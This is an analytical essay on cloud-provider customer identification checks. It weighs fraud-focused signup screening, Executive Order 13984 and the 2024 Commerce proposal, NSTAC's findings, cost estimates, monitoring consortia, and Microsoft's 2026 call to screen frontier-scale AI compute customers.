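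There are four plausible explanations for why signup checks focus on fraud. First, providers bear the losses from fraud but not the harm from attacks. Second, they discover fraud quickly but rarely learn of spying. Third, US law has not imposed a general requirement to identify customers. Fourth, strict checks send customers to competitors. All four could be true at once, but they predict different behavior by providers, so the evidence gives some idea of which matter most.

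### Who pays for the harm

A provider loses money when a customer runs up a bill on a stolen card, because it has supplied computing that it won't be paid for. If a customer uses a paid-for server to break into a hospital's network, the hospital suffers the harm and the provider still gets paid, so the provider doesn't consider that harm when deciding whom to accept.

If this explanation is right, providers should investigate customers most closely when the providers' own money is at stake, and they mostly do. Microsoft may ask for audited accounts before it lets a company pay by bank transfer, but it lists no such request for a company that pays by card. Ho Jun Jia, using a stolen name, became one of AWS's largest users of data before AWS suspended the account over unpaid bills.

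Some of the harm from abuse falls on the provider. Other networks may block a provider's addresses if too many attacks come from them, and cloud companies don't want to be named in news coverage of an attack that shut down a hospital. Industry representatives told NSTAC that their controls target every kind of abuse, whoever commits it. This claim is believable for attacks that somebody reports, because closing one abusive account costs the provider little.

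Providers have less incentive to search for attackers nobody has reported. According to NSTAC, a company that finds abuse on its own systems may face questions or even claims from customers and regulators about a problem nobody knew it had, but if it does nothing, the abuse continues and the victims may hold it liable. Some experts told the committee that this discourages companies, particularly smaller ones, from looking. Providers also have little legal protection if they mistake an innocent customer for an attacker and shut them down.

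### How soon the provider finds out

Cardholders notice when money goes missing, so a provider usually learns about a stolen card within weeks and can use the case to improve its fraud model. A victim of spying may not notice for months and may never learn which cloud account the spies used. Kelly and Saade add that attackers' accounts can sit idle for long periods or look ordinary, so the provider sees few signs of misuse.

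NSTAC received no rigorous studies on how to tell foreign abusers from domestic ones, and no indicators tied specifically to foreign attackers. The government officials who briefed the committee could not say precisely what kind of abuse worried them most. Intelligence agencies presumably know more than they told the committee, but providers can't train detection models on cases that aren't shared with them.

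AWS recommends at least 500 examples of fraud for training a fraud model. If ten in every million signups were state agents, a provider would need 50 million signups to collect 500 examples, even if it eventually recognised every agent. If it recognised only one in ten, it would need 500 million.

### Ten state agents in a million signups

Even with an excellent test, a provider would struggle to identify people this rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider receives a million signups, 5% of them from fraudsters and ten from state agents. It has a separate test for each group, and each test catches 90% of that group and wrongly flags 1% of all other applicants. The table compares the results of the two tests.

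| | Looking for fraudsters | Looking for state agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Bad applicants** | 50,000 | 10 |
| **Bad applicants flagged** | 45,000 | 9 |
| **Others wrongly flagged** | 9,500 | About 10,000 |
| **Share of alarms that are right** | 83% | 0.09%, or about 1 in 1,100 |

A fraud team could refuse everyone the test flagged and be right most of the time. A team looking for state agents would turn away about 10,000 other people to stop nine agents. For half of the people flagged to be agents, the test could wrongly flag only about nine people in a million, instead of the current 10,000.

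However, a low hit rate doesn't by itself make a test useless. If investigating each alarm cost $50, the provider would spend about $500,000, or $55,600 for each of the nine agents. A government might consider that cheap, but the provider would find it expensive because it would bear the full cost while most of the benefit went to others.

More seriously, the example overstates how well the test would work. Nobody has the labelled cases needed to build a test that catches 90% of state agents. Investigators would also have to recognise the nine agents among the 10,009 people flagged, and they might well clear all nine, because a well-prepared agent would have a working card, consistent details and a paid bill.

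A larger share of the test's alarms are right when it is used on a smaller group with a higher base rate. Suppose 1,000 customers rent very large amounts of AI computing, and ten of them are secretly acting for a foreign government. The same test would catch nine and wrongly flag about ten, so nearly half of its alarms would be right. This is a good reason to start with the largest AI customers, although checking only them would miss a hacker who rents one small server.

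### What changes when the law changes

US cloud providers have had no general legal duty to find out who their customers are. Sanctions law forbids them to serve people on government blacklists, which gives them a reason to check customers' names against those lists. But these checks catch only people who give their real names.

The rules in India and China are the best test of this explanation. AWS asks for documents in those countries but not in its ordinary signup elsewhere. This is strong evidence that the law matters, although both countries also have national identity systems that make checking easier.

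Cloud providers put holds on cards and score devices to catch fraud, largely for their own benefit. They go no further because they have no legal duty to check for national-security risk.

### What happens to a provider that asks for more

A provider that asked everyone for a passport would lose some customers to competitors that didn't. One person who briefed NSTAC said that another government's KYC requirements had significantly hurt their business in that country because customers did not want to provide the extra information. This is one unnamed person's report, without figures, but it fits the experience of fraud teams, who ask few applicants for documents mainly because honest people give up when asked.

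US providers were worried even about a law that applied to all of them, which suggests that competition with each other was not the main obstacle. One reason for their worry was foreign competition. NSTAC reports a concern that Chinese providers such as Alibaba and Huawei would gain the most from US identity rules.

Alibaba Cloud's international site applies China's real-name rules only to services in mainland China. A customer in Brazil who wanted a server outside mainland China might find it easier to sign up with Alibaba than with a US provider under the new rules, so the concern that those rules could push customers to Alibaba is reasonable.

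Losses and the law seem to be the main reasons the checks target fraud rather than national-security risk. Competition makes it harder for one provider to adopt stricter checks alone, and without feedback, even a provider determined to catch spies would struggle.

### Executive Order 13984 and the 2024 proposal

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021, the day before he left office. The order directed the Commerce Department to write rules that would make US IaaS providers verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records on them. It also allowed the department to restrict certain foreign customers' access.

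The Biden administration kept the order and made it part of its National Cybersecurity Strategy in March 2023. Officials fought hard for that passage against industry pressure, according to The Record's *Tech industry leaders and White House clash over plan*. On January 29, 2024, Commerce published a proposed rule that would have required a customer identification program (CIP) for foreign customers.

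| What providers would collect | Do they already have it? | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| **Name and address** | Yes, as the customer typed them, sometimes matched to a card | Verifying the customer's identity |
| **Means and source of payment** | Mostly | Little for card customers |
| **Email address and phone number** | Yes | Little |
| **Network addresses used to reach or manage the account** | Usually, in security logs | Keeping them for longer |
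| **Beneficial owners of a company** | Not from ordinary signups | Almost everything |

Commerce would have defined a beneficial owner as anyone who had substantial control of the customer or owned at least 25% of it. Providers would have had to keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. Resellers would have had the same duties.

A provider could have avoided the CIP by persuading Commerce that its programme for deterring abuse was good enough. Joining a consortium that shared data and analysis to detect attackers would have counted in its favour. Exempt providers would still have had to report foreign customers who trained certain large AI models. That duty came from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump rescinded in January 2025.

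Trump did not rescind his 2021 order, and the White House cited it in March 2026 when it renewed the national emergency over malicious cyber activity. But Commerce appears not to have issued a final rule as of December 2026, so providers have no duty to follow the 2024 proposal. To finish the proposal, the department would presumably have to rework at least the part about AI training.

### Would identity checks stop foreign hackers?

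NSTAC concluded in 2023 that making providers verify foreign customers would be unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign attackers. Briefers told it that hackers working for governments, who worry US investigators most, are also the most likely to get past the checks. They could pass as Americans or break into somebody else's server.

NSTAC warns that a rule covering only foreign customers would give attackers, who often disguise themselves as domestic users already, even more reason to do so. It found no method that could separate foreign customers from domestic ones quickly and accurately. A provider that relied on customers' own statements would exempt any hacker who claimed to be in the United States.

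Signup checks also miss attackers who use stolen logins to get into accounts that honest customers opened. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* describes a "robust criminal market" in stolen cloud logins, many of them for dormant accounts. Attackers can also route their traffic through home routers and other devices they have hacked. Kelly and Saade cite a network of more than 200,000 such devices, run by Chinese state hackers, that US authorities acted against in 2024. These hackers would have alternatives if cloud accounts became harder to get.

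#### The industry's part in NSTAC's conclusion

The Record reported that Amazon's Stephen Schmidt and Broadcom's Hock Tan, who led the NSTAC study, had significant support from AWS's head of public policy for cybersecurity. Amazon replied that Schmidt was acting as a member of NSTAC and that the members had approved the recommendations unanimously. The unanimous vote is not very reassuring, since the committee included Microsoft and other technology companies.

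Mark Montgomery, who had directed the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a US inquiry into cyber defence, called the report disappointing. He told The Record it made him wonder whether anyone in the industry believed cloud computing needed higher standards. However, the White House had asked the committee, NSTAC, for ideas that kept the system voluntary.

The point about state hackers is a good one whoever makes it, but NSTAC had little evidence for its prediction. It relied on briefings and acknowledged that nobody understood the scale of the problem well enough to judge the value of possible solutions. It should therefore have been almost as cautious about predicting failure as success.

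The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for cloud, hosting and domain-name companies, quotes NSTAC's finding to argue against the 2024 proposal. The coalition is right that Commerce lacked good evidence that the checks would work. But NSTAC's finding shows only that a committee of industry executives expected the checks to fail.

#### Records and costs

Government officials argued that better records would help with investigations and that checks would make US servers harder for attackers to use. Neither argument depends on identifying spies at signup.

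Records can help investigators even when the name on them is false. Singapore police found Ho through a user ID, although his main AWS account was in somebody else's name. Under the 2024 proposal, an investigator could have asked for payment details and network addresses up to two years after a hacker abandoned an account. If the same card or network address appeared at three providers, the investigator could link accounts held in three different names.

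Identity checks add more to an attacker's costs when the attacker uses more accounts. Suppose a false identity good enough to pass a document check costs $200. A government agency could easily pay that for one server. If it used 500 accounts a year, it would have to spend $100,000 or reuse some identities, and each reused identity would help investigators connect the accounts. Identity checks should therefore work better against hackers who constantly switch accounts than against those who keep the same server for a year.

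The evidence for these benefits is also weak. One government official told NSTAC that they had no data on whether the requirement would be useful, and some financial-sector representatives thought their own KYC checks were of limited use. A senior Biden official told The Record that "in most industries, responsible companies understand who their customers are". That may be a fair standard for providers, but it is not evidence of how many attacks the checks would prevent.

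#### Side effects

If attackers moved to uncooperative providers abroad, US police would find it harder to get records through the courts. Agencies that gather intelligence overseas would face different problems and might gain some opportunities. The attackers would also lose some of the benefit of appearing to be in the US, unless they used hacked devices there.

Other side effects would fall on innocent people. One briefer told NSTAC that people living under authoritarian governments might avoid US services for fear that their details would reach the security police. Others expected that demand for convincing identities would encourage identity theft. Briefers also warned that Europeans could see a rule aimed at foreigners as a new form of US surveillance, which would hurt US companies and relations with allies. A rule for all customers would avoid that complaint and remove the reason to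 pose as an American, but it would put many more people through the checks.

### What would the checks cost?

Commerce estimated that each identity check under its proposal would take 20 minutes and cost $39. In response, the Internet Infrastructure Coalition cited a 2022 survey of global banks, in which a single KYC review took 31 to 210 days and cost $500 to $4,500, about 13 to 115 times Commerce's estimate.

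The two estimates are not really comparable. A review that lasts at least a month sounds like a review of a company with several owners, in which the bank also studies the client's business and money-laundering risk. It can't be the check an ordinary person goes through when opening a bank account online. The 2024 proposal asked for a CIP, which is only part of KYC. The survey also came from Fenergo, which sells software for managing these reviews and so has some interest in showing how slow and expensive they are.

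Commerce's $39 estimate is probably too high for an individual who can photograph a passport and take a selfie, and much too low for a company owned through three holding companies. Suppose that 95 of every 100 foreign customers are individuals who cost $1.50 each to check, and five are companies. If each company cost $500 to check, the average would be about $26. If each cost $4,500, the average would be about $226, nearly six times the estimate. The total cost depends mostly on how many companies a provider has to check and how far it has to trace their owners.

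The coalition's argument about the number of checks is stronger. A provider can't verify only its foreign customers without first finding out who is foreign, and the coalition expects cautious companies to end up checking everyone. If 40% of customers were foreign, checking everyone would take two and a half times as many checks as checking only the foreign ones. The coalition also objects that Commerce defined IaaS so broadly that the rule could cover blogging platforms and online storage. Commerce could fix that by narrowing the definition, without abandoning identity checks.

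Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that providers already hold much of the information needed to oversee customers who use large amounts of AI computing. This is largely true of billing details, contact details and usage records, so requiring providers to keep that data should be fairly cheap. The claim is weaker for legal identity and ownership, because ordinary signups don't check them.

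The largest cost may not appear in either estimate. In the illustrative figures used earlier, a document check costs the provider $21.50 per honest applicant, $20 of it because some applicants give up. Checking a million applicants would cost about $21.5 million. If ten of them were state agents who would each do $10 million of damage, the checks would have to stop at least 22% of the agents to be worth their cost to society.

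If all providers had to ask, fewer people would give up. With a dropout rate of 2% instead of 10%, the cost would fall to $5.5 million, and the checks would need to stop only 5.5% of the agents. The damage figure is invented, and a different one would change the threshold a lot. But the example shows that a check can be a bad investment for a provider and a good one for the public, even if most state agents get through. Settling the matter would require measuring how many agents the checks stop, which neither side has done.

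Michael Daniel, a former Obama administration official who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a non-profit for sharing threat information, told The Record that KYC had cost the financial industry billions of dollars and that the national-security concerns might justify a similar expense for cloud companies. But he first wanted to know whether another method could find malicious accounts for less money and with less personal data.

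### Watching the account after signup

Kelly and Saade, whose report Daniel helped with, propose such a method. They think a customer identification program (CIP) would add significant costs without a matching reduction in risk, because it mainly checks identity when the account opens. They would rather providers manage risk throughout the life of an account, and they recommend building on the exemption in the 2024 proposal.

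Their plan depends on a consortium of US cloud providers, which reputable foreign providers and security companies could join later. The members would use *federated learning*, in which each provider trains a model on its own customers' data and shares only the resulting adjustments to the model. The consortium combines these adjustments into a better shared model and sends it to every member. A small provider could then benefit from patterns found in a large provider's data, without either handing over its customers' records.

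Monitoring is more useful than signup checks when criminals steal an old account from an honest customer, because the customer's identity was correct but the account may suddenly behave differently. Monitoring is less useful against hackers who abandon an account within days, because the provider has little time to notice them. Signup records are more useful in those cases, since they remain after the hacker has gone.

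The consortium would also reduce the shortage of examples, but not end it. If ten in every million signups were state agents, a provider with a million signups a year would need 50 years to see 500 agents. Ten such providers together would need five years, or 50 if they recognised only one agent in ten. Government agencies are among the most likely to know which accounts belong to spies, but Kelly and Saade advise against making them standing members, so the consortium would need another regular way to get tips from them.

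The plan suits the cloud companies that helped shape it, including Microsoft, which partly funded the work. An exempt provider would not have to set up a Customer Identification Program (CIP), so the government would lose many of the identity records it wanted. That could be reasonable if monitoring caught more attackers, but Commerce would need to measure the results before granting exemptions freely.

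Monitoring and record-keeping can be combined. A less expensive rule could require every provider to keep payment details and network addresses for a fixed period, and require document and ownership checks only for customers who look risky or rent a lot of computing power.

### Microsoft's call for mandatory checks

On December 8, 2026, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked Congress to pass an AI safety law in the first half of 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft says 'AI is slipping beyond our control', seeks a safety law*). Part of his plan would require cloud providers to know their customers. According to *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (The News International, 2026), providers would have to screen customers who develop AI on the providers' computers and report suspicious behaviour.

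The white paper behind the plan, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), covers a narrower group of customers, those who get "frontier-scale compute" or elevated access to high-risk AI capabilities. Millions of people might count as developing AI, including students on free trials, but only a small number of customers rent computing on the scale of the leading AI companies. The share who pose a national-security risk is probably much higher in this smaller group, which is a strong reason to limit the checks to it.

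For that group, Microsoft proposes much more than a check at signup. Providers would identify the customer, find out who ultimately controls the access, and watch for later signs that somebody had taken over the account, evaded the checks or seriously misused the service. Microsoft also wants governments to agree on minimum standards for verifying beneficial owners and keeping records. This is full KYC, and *AI Safety Laws Must Pass by 2027, Microsoft Urges* (Mills, 2026) reports that Microsoft compares it to the anti-money-laundering rules that banks adopted after September 11.

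Microsoft had a representative on NSTAC when the committee opposed identity checks for foreign customers. Microsoft's current position is not necessarily a reversal, because NSTAC was considering a rule for foreign IaaS customers of every size, most of whom rent very little, while the white paper focuses on a few who rent a great deal.

The proposal also suits Microsoft. A law would apply to its US competitors too, and common international standards would make it harder for foreign ones to attract customers by asking fewer questions. Microsoft already negotiates contracts with its largest customers and can afford compliance staff. A small company that rents out AI chips might find the same duty much harder to meet. None of this makes the proposal wrong, but Congress should ask smaller providers what it would cost them.

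Smith said that customer checks could help protect against misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Microsoft wants to exempt these models from mandatory government testing, so a check by the cloud provider could be one of the few controls on someone who adapts one to cause harm. Such a check would not affect anyone who ran the model on their own hardware.

The export rule already gives some data-centre operators a reason to ask whether a customer has a parent company in China or another listed country. Under Microsoft's proposal, large AI customers from any country, including the US, would be asked who controls them, so a foreign customer would gain less by posing as American. But a threshold set at frontier scale would not change ordinary signups, and a foreign hacker could still rent one small server with a working card and phone.
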